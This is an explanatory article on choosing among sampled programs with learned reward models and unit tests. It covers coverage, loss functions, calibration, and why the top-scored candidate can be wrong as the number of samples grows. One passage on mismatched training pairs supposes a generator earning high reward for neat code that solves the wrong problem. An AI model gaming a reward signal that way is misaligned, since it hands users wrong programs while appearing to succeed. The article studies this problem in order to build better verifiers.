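# Choosing among sampled programs with a learned reward model, and how running tests limits its errors

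## Background: sampling programs, scoring them and running them

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without changing the model. The user gives it the same task N times, collects N different answers and keeps the one that a separate check rates highest. The method also works for essays and mathematics, but programs have the advantage that anyone can run them and see the output. The check can be a second model that reads a program and scores it, or it can be a test of the program's behaviour on a few inputs, and the two make different kinds of errors.

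### A small task and two programs

Consider an exercise from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The program receives a string of number words, such as "three one five", and must return them in increasing order. This program is correct:

```python
ORDER = ["zero", "one", "two", "three", "four",
         "five", "six", "seven", "eight", "nine"]

def sort_numbers(text):
    return " ".join(sorted(text.split(), key=ORDER.index))
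```

This one is wrong:

```python
def sort_numbers(text):
    words = text.split()
    return " ".join(w for w in ORDER if w in words)
```

The wrong program goes through the ten number words in order and keeps each one that occurs in the input. For "three one five", both programs return "one three five". For "two one two", the correct program returns "one two two", but the wrong one returns "one two" because it visits each word only once. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows a program written by Code Llama 7B that loses repeated words in the same way and still passes HumanEval's original tests.

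The language model that writes the programs is the generator, and each complete program it writes for a task is a candidate. A unit test runs a candidate on a chosen input and compares the result with the output a correct program should give. For example, a unit test can pair the input "three one five" with the expected output "one three five", but this test does not distinguish between the two programs above.

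Experiments on program selection need two sets of tests. A search may run the public tests while it looks for a solution, but the private tests are used only to judge the final program. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) uses the two sets this way. The separation is necessary because a program chosen for passing certain tests will pass them, so those tests can't measure how good the choice was. If "three one five" is the public test, the error will go unnoticed unless "two one two" is among the private tests.

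The split into public and private tests depends on the benchmark. For HumanEval, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, use the original tests as the public set and held-out tests from HumanEval+, which adds many more cases to the same tasks, as the private set. They do the same for MBPP, another collection of simple Python exercises. BigCodeBench has no ready-made division, so they split each task's tests themselves. In all such experiments, "correct" means that a program passed the private tests. Those tests cover a finite list of inputs, so a program that passes them may still fail on some other input. A faulty private test can also make a sound program count as wrong.

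### Why people sample many programs

A language model writes a program piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so the same request yields different programs. If each candidate has probability p of being correct, and the candidates are independent, then all N of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one is correct, called coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

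With p = 0.27 and N = 10, the chance that every candidate fails is 0.73^10, or about 4%, which puts coverage at 96%.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects on GitHub. On SWE-bench Lite, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which the researchers suspected had seen little code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems at any number of samples.

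To measure coverage at k samples, Brown and colleagues did not simply draw k programs and look. They drew a larger number N for each problem, counted the correct ones, C, and calculated the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

averaged over all problems. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, this gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The name pass@k is common in the literature on code and means the same thing as coverage.

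The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N is too optimistic when p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose a generator solves one task half the time and another 4% of the time, for an average of 27%. After ten tries, it has almost certainly solved the easy task but has only a 34% chance of having solved the hard one. Average coverage is therefore 67%, not the 96% the formula gives. Most of the samples on the easy task add little, because the first few usually solve it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports a similar gap in real data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, 27% of the time, but its measured coverage at ten tries is 61% because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

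On any single problem, the chance that every sample fails falls exponentially, by a constant factor for each additional sample. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms this for individual problems but finds that the average over problems improves only as a power law, where each further constant-factor gain requires multiplying the number of samples. The average improves more slowly because problems with very small success rates account for most of the remaining failures once the others are solved.

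### Coverage is not success

A user who asks for a program wants one program, but sampling might produce fifty candidates, of which one may be correct. A person or an automatic method has to choose among them, and a correct candidate helps the user only if it is chosen.

The loss can be very large. Using the MATH samples released by Brown and colleagues, Iyengar compared coverage with majority voting, which selects the most common final answer. Coverage reaches 98%, while majority voting stays near 43%. This happens because the right answer to a hard problem may appear only once in a hundred samples, which is enough to count towards coverage but far too rare to win a vote. In the original study, a reward model, which scores each answer, did not close the gap either. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement among the three selection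 methods tested was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Those are mathematics answers, which cannot be run. For programs, the gap is much smaller when good tests are available, but it remains. The table gives results from Galanti and colleagues, who sampled 50 candidates per task from Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and used public tests to choose among them.

| Benchmark | One candidate correct | Chosen program correct | Coverage at 50 |
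|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 83.6% | 88.6% |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, the pool contained a correct program but a wrong one was submitted for between 4% and 5% of tasks. LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer programming problems, shows no such gap, but its coverage is low partly because the model never put its program in the format the evaluation required on 93 of the 175 tasks.

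The loss grows when the evidence is weaker. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 64 candidates per task from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval+ and chose among them with model-written tests. The first candidate was correct on 77.95% of tasks, the chosen one on 82.07%, and at least one of the 64 on 94.48%. Selection thus achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. They call the remaining 12.4 points recoverable mis-selection, where the pool contains a correct program but the selector returns a wrong one.

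It helps to treat the final success rate as a product:

success = coverage × P(correct program chosen, given that one exists).

For Qwen3.6-27B on HumanEval+ the second factor is 93.9/98.2, or about 96%, and for majority voting on MATH it is about 44%. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review of such experiments, argues for measuring all three quantities separately. This is sensible because a higher success rate could come from a better generator, more samples or a better selector, and the final figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

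Galanti and colleagues divide the failures further, as the sorting task illustrates. If every candidate drops repeated words, generation has failed and no selector can pick a correct program. If the pool contains both programs shown above but the only test is "three one five", both produce the same result, so the test cannot distinguish them. If the tests include "two one two" alongside several faulty tests, a selection rule that weights all tests equally may still pick the wrong program. More samples help only with the first failure. The other two require better tests or a better selection rule.

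### Scoring and running

A learned verifier, also called a reward model, takes the task and the text of a program and returns a score. Developers train it on programs whose correctness they know, so that correct programs should get higher scores. Best-of-N with a learned verifier scores all N candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, without running the programs or needing any tests. The score also distinguishes between programs that all fail, so it can favour a nearly correct program over a nonsensical one.

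But a ranking puts one program first even when every candidate is wrong. If all ten candidates for the sorting task lose repeated words, one of them still ranks first, and its rank doesn't show that it has a bug. The score is only a prediction of correctness based on how the code looks, and it can be wrong.

Execution instead tests each candidate on its own, and a candidate is accepted only if it gives the expected output. All the candidates can fail, which is a reason to keep looking. The result is also a fact rather than a prediction, but only about the input tested. Running the wrong sorting program shows that it returns "one three five" for "three one five", but not what it does with any other input.

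Stroebl and colleagues make the same distinction between ranking candidates and accepting or rejecting each one, and note that the word "verifier" often covers both. But a developer can turn a score into an accept-or-reject decision by setting a threshold, and can rank programs by how many tests they pass. Many systems combine scoring with tests. Galanti and colleagues produced the figures in the table above by running the public tests on every candidate and keeping the passing program to which the generator had assigned the highest average probability. That score comes from the generator rather than a trained verifier, but it breaks ties among passing programs in the same way.

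### Two error measures with one name

Tests can reject correct programs or accept wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same program. Rejecting a correct program wastes a sample, but a search can often make up for this by drawing more. Accepting a wrong program is more serious, because the user receives it.

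Researchers use "false positive rate" for two different measures of how often wrong programs pass. One is the false acceptance rate, f, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The other is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Its complement, the share of accepted programs that are correct, is the precision of acceptance. The invented counts below show how much the two measures can differ. Two generators each write 1,000 programs, and the same tests check them all.

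| | Stronger generator | Weaker generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 400 | 100 |
| Correct and accepted | 380 | 95 |
| Wrong programs | 600 | 900 |
| Wrong and accepted | 60 | 90 |
| False acceptance rate | 60/600 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% |
| Precision of acceptance | 380/440 = 86% | 95/185 = 51% |

The tests are equally strict with both generators, yet a passing program from the weaker one is barely more likely to be right than wrong. If the tests accept a share τ of correct programs (95% here), then

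precision = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)),

so precision depends on the generator's accuracy p as well as on the tests.

Published results can seem to contradict each other because they measure different rates. Stroebl and colleagues measured how many of the programs that passed HumanEval's original tests were correct, and found that the share was lower for weaker models. Iyengar took samples from the same release and measured how many of the wrong programs passed. That share was higher for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, even though a short list of tests misses more of them as a percentage. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program. Out of 1,000 programs from each model, the tests accept about 14 wrong and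 100 correct programs from the weak model, so 88% of its accepted programs are correct (its precision). They accept 31 wrong and 900 correct programs from the strong model, a precision of 97%.

A learned verifier and a set of tests are both fallible, so an obvious response is to use them together. In Jain and colleagues' system, the program the verifier chooses must also pass the public tests. If it fails, the generator tries again until it runs out of turns. What happens when the verifier picks a wrong program, and how much of the damage does running the code prevent?

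## How a reward model learns to score programs

Tests label each program in a collection as right or wrong, and developers train a language model to serve as the verifier, or reward model, by adjusting it until its scores match those labels. The verifier's later choices, including its errors, therefore depend on which programs were in the collection and how reliable their labels were.

### Collecting and labelling programs

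Jain and colleagues start from tasks with trusted tests, the 374 training exercises of MBPP. The generator writes programs for each task, and the researchers run every program on all of the task's tests, including the private ones. Using the private tests is fair because they later evaluate the system on other tasks. Each program gets a label r, which is 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A second model learns to predict r from the task x and the program y.

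The reward model, or verifier, starts as a copy of the language model the generator is built on, either Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An added final layer outputs a single number, the score R(x, y). The verifier reads only the task x and the program y, not the earlier attempts or their error messages, so a program gets the same score in whichever turn the generator writes it.

Labels could instead record the share of tests a program passes. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026), which trains a model to rank candidate programs, argues against this. A program that fails one edge case is still incorrect, and the share depends partly on how many tests happen to cover the fault. The sorting program that drops repeated words would pass 90% of a suite in which one input in ten repeats a word, but only 50% if half the inputs do.

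Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a reward model in *CodeScaler*. For one, they counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. For the other, they accepted any program that passed more than 70% of them. The strict version did slightly better on all four benchmarks when choosing among eight candidates. On average, it picked a correct program 42.88% of the time, compared with 42.41% for the other version.

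### Three ways to turn labels into scores

The most direct method treats the score as a probability of correctness between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the binary cross-entropy loss, where log is the natural logarithm:

loss = −[r log R + (1 − r) log(1 − R)].

Only one of the two terms counts for any given program. Suppose the verifier gives the correct sorting program a score of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.7. The loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22 for the correct program and −log 0.3 = 1.20 for the wrong one. If training lowers the wrong program's score to 0.1, its loss drops to −log 0.9 = 0.11. (Jain and colleagues' paper misprints the formula with log R in both terms. The loss for a wrong program would then fall without limit as its score approached zero.)

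Training with cross-entropy also lets the score be read as a probability that the program is correct. For a group of programs the verifier can't distinguish, the average loss is lowest when the score equals the share that are correct. If 70% are correct, scoring them all 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.76, while scoring them all 0.7 gives the minimum, 0.61. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property to get scores that can serve as confidence estimates, though for mathematics answers rather than programs.

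Best-of-N needs only a ranking, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains for that alone. It takes a correct program and a wrong program for the same task, with scores R⁺ and R⁻ that can be any numbers:

loss = −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the correct sorting program scores 2.0 and the wrong one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.70. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also give a loss of 0.20, because only the difference enters the formula, so you can't tell from a score of 10.5 alone whether a program is correct. Tasks that the generator always solves or never solves provide no pairs of one correct and one wrong program, so they add nothing to this kind of training.

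A third method keeps the language model as it is and asks it a question. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, train a model to judge whether a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, has fixed a reported bug. The model must answer with a single token, YES or NO. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so the score can be calculated as

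score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum removes the probability that the model gives to all other tokens. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so it works almost exactly like cross-entropy.

*SWE-Critix* (2026) adds written reasoning before the verifier's yes-or-no judgment. A stronger model first compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and summarises what made the difference. The verifier learns to imitate a small set of these summaries. It then trains on many more attempts without summaries, using unit-test results to check whether each judgment was right.

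### Which loss picks better programs

Jain and colleagues compared the first two losses by training one verifier with each, on programs written by the unmodified 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and using both for best-of-N on MBPP and HumanEval. The Bradley-Terry verifier picked correct programs more often on both benchmarks. Their explanation is that it is easier to learn which of two programs is better than to learn how likely each is to be correct.

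Pairing can also produce more training examples from the same programs. Four correct and six wrong programs give ten examples for cross-entropy but 24 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong program. *SemOPT* (2026), which scores code written to solve optimisation problems, gives this as a reason for using Bradley-Terry. It adds that training on labelled programs one at a time makes a model more likely to learn superficial patterns.

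But *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a related pair of losses. It measures AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if two correct programs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct program scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A code reward model trained with squared error, the squared difference between a program's score and its target value, reached AUCs of 0.787 and 0.793 in two tests. The Bradley-Terry version reached 0.674 and 0.667, below the 0.712 and 0.730 of the general-purpose baseline reward model.

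The two results conflict less than they seem to. Best-of-N compares programs written for the same task, which is what the Bradley-Terry loss trains. An AUC calculated over many tasks at once also compares programs written for different tasks, which the loss never does. For a different verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench issues, Iyengar measured an AUC of 0.79 over all issues together but 0.75 within single issues. The pooled AUC was higher partly because the verifier tended to give higher scores on issues that the agent solved more often, which doesn't help choose between two attempts at the same issue.

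Neither comparison shows which loss is better in general. Jain and colleagues used a very small model and a few hundred training tasks. The intended use is probably a better guide. A pairwise loss is enough for ranking, but a system that accepts or rejects programs at a fixed score needs scores that mean the same thing on every task.

### Whose programs to train on

A verifier also has to recognise the mistakes that the current generator makes. As developers train a generator, its old mistakes become rarer and new ones replace them, so a verifier trained on the original model's programs may miss the new ones. Jain and colleagues therefore sample new programs in each round of training, add them to the earlier ones and retrain the verifier.

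Researchers tested how much the source of a verifier's training programs matters by having two verifiers choose among programs from the same trained 1-billion-parameter generator. One verifier was trained on the base model's programs and the other on the trained generator's own programs (on-policy data). The on-policy verifier chose correct programs more often, by up to 4.3 percentage points depending on the number of candidates.

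Zhu and colleagues wanted programs of widely varying quality, so they collected them from a generator while it was learning. They trained the generator, Qwen3-8B-Base, by reinforcement learning on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems, using test results as the reward. DeepCoder includes a problem only if it has at least five tests and its official solution passes all of them. The generator wrote eight programs per problem, and the researchers paired those that passed every test with those that failed at least one. After discarding everything from the first 100 of 250 training steps, they had 52,574 pairs. They used these to continue training an existing general-purpose reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

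They also added pairs in which the losing program was a solution to some other problem, increasing the data by about 30%. Without such examples, a reward model might learn to favour well-written code largely regardless of the task. A generator trained on its scores could then get a high reward for a neat program that solves the wrong problem. On held-out data that included mismatched programs, the extra pairs raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.990. Raising the proportion to 50% brought no further gain.

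Zhu and colleagues check the syntax of each program before scoring it, because a reward model works only from the text and may give a high score to code that looks plausible but can't run. This step is unnecessary when tests supply the reward, since a program with a missing bracket fails as soon as it runs. The researchers accept only answers with a single complete block of code, and run a parser over the block to confirm that it is valid Python. An answer that fails either check gets a reward of zero.

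Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so a broken program given a score of zero could still rank above a valid one. The researchers therefore pass each valid program's score z through the function ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. A raw score of −2 becomes 0.13 and a raw score of 4 becomes 4.02, so any valid program ranks above any broken one. They designed the check for reinforcement learning, but a best-of-N search could also use it with very little extra computation, since a program can be parsed without being run. The check would not help with the sorting task, where both programs are valid Python.

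On programs from the generator's training run, the resulting reward model scored a correct program above a wrong one 87.9% of the time, and its highest-scored program in a group of eight was correct 79.8% of the time.

The model had apparently learned to treat length and technical vocabulary as signs of correctness. Zhu and colleagues examined 347 groups in which the top-scored program was wrong. Their code was 28% longer than that of correct top-scored programs and contained 37% more keywords associated with algorithms. In another 166 groups, the lowest-scored answer was correct. These answers were half as long as the wrong answers that came last in other groups. In one problem, the task is to find the fewest swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all the black ones to the right. A short, correct program, which counts the black balls seen so far and adds that count at each white one,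 scored 3.9, while a wrong program with explanatory comments scored 7.5.

### Scoring whole repair sessions

Shum and colleagues extend this approach from short functions to an agent's whole session, or trajectory, which includes every message, command and output, along with the final change to the code. They collected more than 400,000 trajectories from three models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, working on several public collections of software issues. About 100,000 were usable. The labels come from tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed.

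They judge a verifier by its AUC, by the share of issues it resolves when it picks one trajectory from 32, and by its expected calibration error. To calculate the last of these, they sort trajectories into ten bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that are correct. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of trajectories in each bin:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|.

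Suppose 60 of 100 trajectories have scores around 0.9 but only 42 of them (70%) are correct, while the other 40 have scores around 0.2 and eight (20%) are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between score and fraction correct, weighted by group size, which is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Calibration has no effect on best-of-N, because halving every score would worsen calibration but leave the same trajectory in first place. Calibration matters when a system uses the score as a probability, such as when deciding whether to accept a program.

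The amount of training data had a large effect. With more than about 20,000 examples, results generally improved as the verifier chose among more candidates, but with fewer than about 5,000 they could get worse. Shum and colleagues argue that a larger pool is more likely to contain a trajectory unlike anything in the training data, and that the verifier chooses wrongly if it mistakenly gives even one wrong trajectory the highest score. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times the error with 100,000. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 examples.

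The ratio of successful to failed training trajectories mainly affected calibration. Shum and colleagues varied it from 2:1 to 1:8 while keeping the total fixed. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's trajectories, the calibration error was 0.080 at 2:1 and 0.349 at 1:8. This is probably because a verifier trained mostly on failures underestimates the chance of success, and Flash resolves about half of the issues. The 2:1 ratio also gave the highest AUC for both Qwen models. For selection, however, the 1:4 ratio did better on Qwen3-Coder-Max's trajectories, where the chosen trajectories resolved 71.8% of issues, against 71.0% at 2:1.

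On-policy data helped much less here than in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Selecting with verifiers trained on the Qwen models' own trajectories gave a resolve rate only 0.4 points higher than selecting with verifiers trained on Claude's. Training on a mixture of the two gave the highest AUC for both models, but selection improved for Flash and got worse for Max. The advantage of on-policy data may shrink as the training set grows and covers more kinds of mistakes.

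The table compares the final verifier with two earlier ones, from the SWE-Gym and DeepSWE projects, on SWE-bench Verified. None of the three runs any code when scoring. Each chooses one of 32 trajectories per issue.

| Verifier | AUC (Flash) | Calibration error (Flash) | Issues resolved (Flash) | Issues resolved (Max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | – | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% | 65.4% |
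| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Selecting with SWE-RM raises the success rate by 10.4 points for Flash and 7.6 for Max. Selecting with the SWE-Gym verifier does slightly worse than making a single attempt, even though its AUC is almost the same as SWE-RM's. AUC weights every comparison between a correct and a wrong trajectory equally, but selection depends only on which trajectory scores highest.

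Much of SWE-RM's advantage comes from reading long sessions. It can read about 256,000 tokens, while the SWE-Gym verifier can read about 32,000. When Shum and colleagues limited SWE-RM to 32,000 tokens, only 12.5% of sessions fitted, and its choices resolved 67.4% of issues, barely more than Max resolves in a single attempt. At 256,000 tokens, every session fitted and its choices resolved 74.4%.

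### When the generator changes

Developers often replace the model that generates programs, but a reward model trained on the old generator's programs can still usefully rank the new one's. Zhu and colleagues' reward model learned from a Qwen model's programs, but it also helped with models from other families. When it chose among eight candidates on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's success rate rose from 15.9% to 21.8%, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct's from 18.4% to 25.1%.

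A fixed threshold transfers less well from one generator to another. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With the same threshold for both generators, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19, about what would be expected by chance.

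Scores had risen across the whole range, for right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 accepts 90% of a weaker generator's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If a stronger generator's answers all score 0.1 higher, the same threshold would accept more of both kinds, and raising it to 0.6 would restore the original rates. The shift doesn't affect best-of-N with a single generator, because the order of the candidates stays the same. But if a pool mixes programs from two generators, best-of-N could favour one generator's programs for reasons unrelated to correctness.

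Iyengar's experiment used mathematics answers from two models of the same family, so the size of the shift for programs is uncertain. Shum and colleagues' results suggest that calibration changes with the generator for programs too. The verifier they trained at a 2:1 ratio had a calibration error of 0.080 on Flash's trajectories and 0.121 on Max's. Anyone who relies on a threshold should therefore reset it for each new generator. This requires a labeled sample of that generator's programs, and the labels usually come from running tests.

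### Labels inherit the gaps in the tests

Suppose the only test for the sorting task is "three one five". The program that drops repeated words passes and gets the label r = 1. Cross-entropy training then raises its score. Bradley-Terry training never uses a pair that labels it worse than the correct program, and may use one that labels it better than a program that crashes. Either way, the verifier learns to score code of this kind as correct.

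Measuring how much of a program's code a test runs doesn't solve the problem. KodCode, a large collection of programming problems with model-written tests, requires its tests to run every branch of the reference code. The single input "three one five" already runs every branch of the wrong sorting program, because it contains some of the ten number words and not others.

Zhu and colleagues compared a reward model built from KodCode with one built from DeepCoder, whose tests are more reliable. They used each to train a generator on a third set of problems. The generator trained with the DeepCoder reward model solved 15.95% of problems from the competition site Codeforces, compared with 11.58% for the one trained with the KodCode reward model. On CodeContests, the figures were 30.75% and 28.19%. KodCode and DeepCoder also contain different problems, so better tests may not account for the whole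 difference.

Shum and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels are wrong. They removed every issue for which no trajectory succeeded, because the cause is often an overly strict test or a vague issue description. This filter can't find tests that are too lenient, since those produce plenty of apparent successes. The researchers expect a large and varied training set to make up for the remaining errors. That is reasonable for random errors, which tend to cancel out over many tasks. It is less likely to work when many test suites omit the same kind of input, because the verifier is then repeatedly trained to score programs that mishandle that input as correct.

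Such errors can be common. On Iyengar's figures, if a verifier were trained on the results of HumanEval's original tests, nearly a third of GPT-4o's wrong programs would be labelled correct in its training data. Combining this verifier with the same tests in a search would give little protection against these faults, because the verifier would have learned to favour wrong programs that pass the tests.

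## Why the highest-scored program can be wrong

Even a verifier trained on reliable labels makes mistakes, and best-of-N tends to favor programs that the verifier overrates. It picks the program with the highest of N scores, which may be correct or just badly overrated. Sampling more programs makes it more likely that the candidates include a correct one, but also a badly overrated one, so the success rate can rise or fall as N grows.

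### The maximum of many noisy scores

Suppose a verifier's scores for wrong programs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the only correct program scores 2.0. A single wrong program has a 2.3% chance of scoring higher. With ten wrong programs, the chance that at least one scores higher is 21% (1 − 0.977^10), and with 100 it is 90%. The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong program that it scores far too high.

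The winning score is therefore usually too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, where the score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z and both are normally distributed. The expected quality of a program with score s is

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If X and Z both have mean 0 and the same variance, a program that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, so half of its apparent advantage is noise. But a higher score still means a higher expected quality in this case, so drawing more candidates never makes the choice worse on average. If the success rate falls as more candidates are drawn, a different kind of error must be the cause.

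### A formula for top-score selection

A larger pool also contains more correct programs, which compete for first place too. Iyengar derives a success rate that takes account of both. Divide the scores into bins, from lowest to highest. For one sampled program, r_c[b] is the probability that it is correct and scores in bin b, and r_w[b] is the probability that it is wrong and scores in bin b. Their sum, r[b], is the probability of landing in the bin at all. R_b is the probability of landing in bin b or any lower bin, and it is 0 below the lowest bin. The probability that the top-scored of N candidates is correct is then

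P_N = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) × r_c[b] / r[b].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the highest-scored candidate falls in bin b. It equals the probability that all N candidates fall in bin b or lower, R_b^N, minus the probability that they all fall below bin b, R_{b−1}^N. The fraction r_c[b] / r[b] is the bin's precision, the share of its programs that are correct. If several candidates share the highest bin, the selector picks one at random.

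Here is an example with three bins and a generator that is right 30% of the time.

| Bin | Correct, r_c | Wrong, r_w | Total, r | Cumulative, R | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.130 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.741 |
| Top | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.250 |

The verifier is mostly sensible. Most wrong programs get low scores and most correct ones get high scores, but three quarters of the few programs with top scores are wrong. For N = 5, the probabilities that the best candidate falls in each bin are:

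- low: 0.69^5 = 0.156
- high: 0.96^5 − 0.69^5 = 0.815 − 0.156 = 0.659
- top: 1 − 0.96^5 = 0.185

Multiplying each by the bin's precision gives

P_5 = 0.156 × 0.130 + 0.659 × 0.741 + 0.185 × 0.250 = 0.020 + 0.488 + 0.046 = 0.55.

The same calculation for other values of N gives the following results.

| N | Coverage | Best candidate is in the top bin | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
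| 5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

At first, adding candidates helps because it makes the pool more likely to contain a program with a high score. After N = 7, it does more harm than good because the pool becomes likely to contain a program with a top score, and such programs are correct less often than those with slightly lower scores. With 100 candidates, the pool almost certainly contains a correct program, but the selected program is less likely to be correct than a single random sample.

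As N grows, R_b^N shrinks to zero for every bin except the top one, so the success rate approaches the top bin's precision, which is 25% here. Accuracy in the other bins doesn't affect this limit. The example verifier has an AUC of 0.77, close to the 0.78 that SWE-RM reached on one model's repair sessions. If the top bin held 0.03 correct and 0.01 wrong instead, the AUC would rise only to 0.80, but the limit would rise from 25% to 75%.

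The formula assumes that the candidates for a task are independent, so near-identical programs can make it inaccurate. It also applies to one task at a time, and a benchmark's success rate is the average of P_N over its tasks. The main practical difficulty is estimating the top bin, since 100 labelled programs would include only about four from a bin as rare as the one above. Iyengar had this difficulty when forecasting top-score selection on SWE-bench Verified. Replacing the observed extremes of the score distribution with those of a normal curve changed the forecast from 5 points too high to 7 points too low.

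### Which errors make success fall

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a version of the formula without bins. They replace each score with its rank u, a number from 0 for the lowest-scored programs to 1 for the highest. If Q(u) is the share of programs at rank u that are correct, then

P_N = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight N u^(N−1) moves towards u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that success can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, and that if Q rises to a single peak and then falls, success also has at most one peak. They also show that a fault confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. In the three-bin example, the fault affects the top 4% of scores, so it dominates once N is well above 25. A success rate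 that rises up to N = 32 is therefore weak evidence about success at N = 1,000.

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose again that the score is the true quality plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score is better explained by high quality, and success keeps rising. With Laplace errors, whose probability shrinks by a constant factor for each extra unit of size, success levels off. For example, if correct programs have quality 1, wrong ones have quality 0, the Laplace scale is 1 and 30% of programs are correct, the limit is 0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7), or 54%. With heavier-tailed errors, an error of 11 is nearly as likely as one of 10. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and success eventually returns to the generator's 30%.

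Normally distributed errors can do even more harm if they vary more for wrong programs. Suppose correct programs' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, while wrong programs' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A correct program outscores a wrong one 81% of the time. But a wrong program is about 40 times as likely as a correct one to score above 3, so with enough candidates the highest-scored program is almost always wrong. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that selection under such errors tends towards whichever quality level has the most variable scores. Code could plausibly behave this way, since wrong programs range from obvious nonsense to long, well-commented code that looks professional.

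### Declines on mathematics and text

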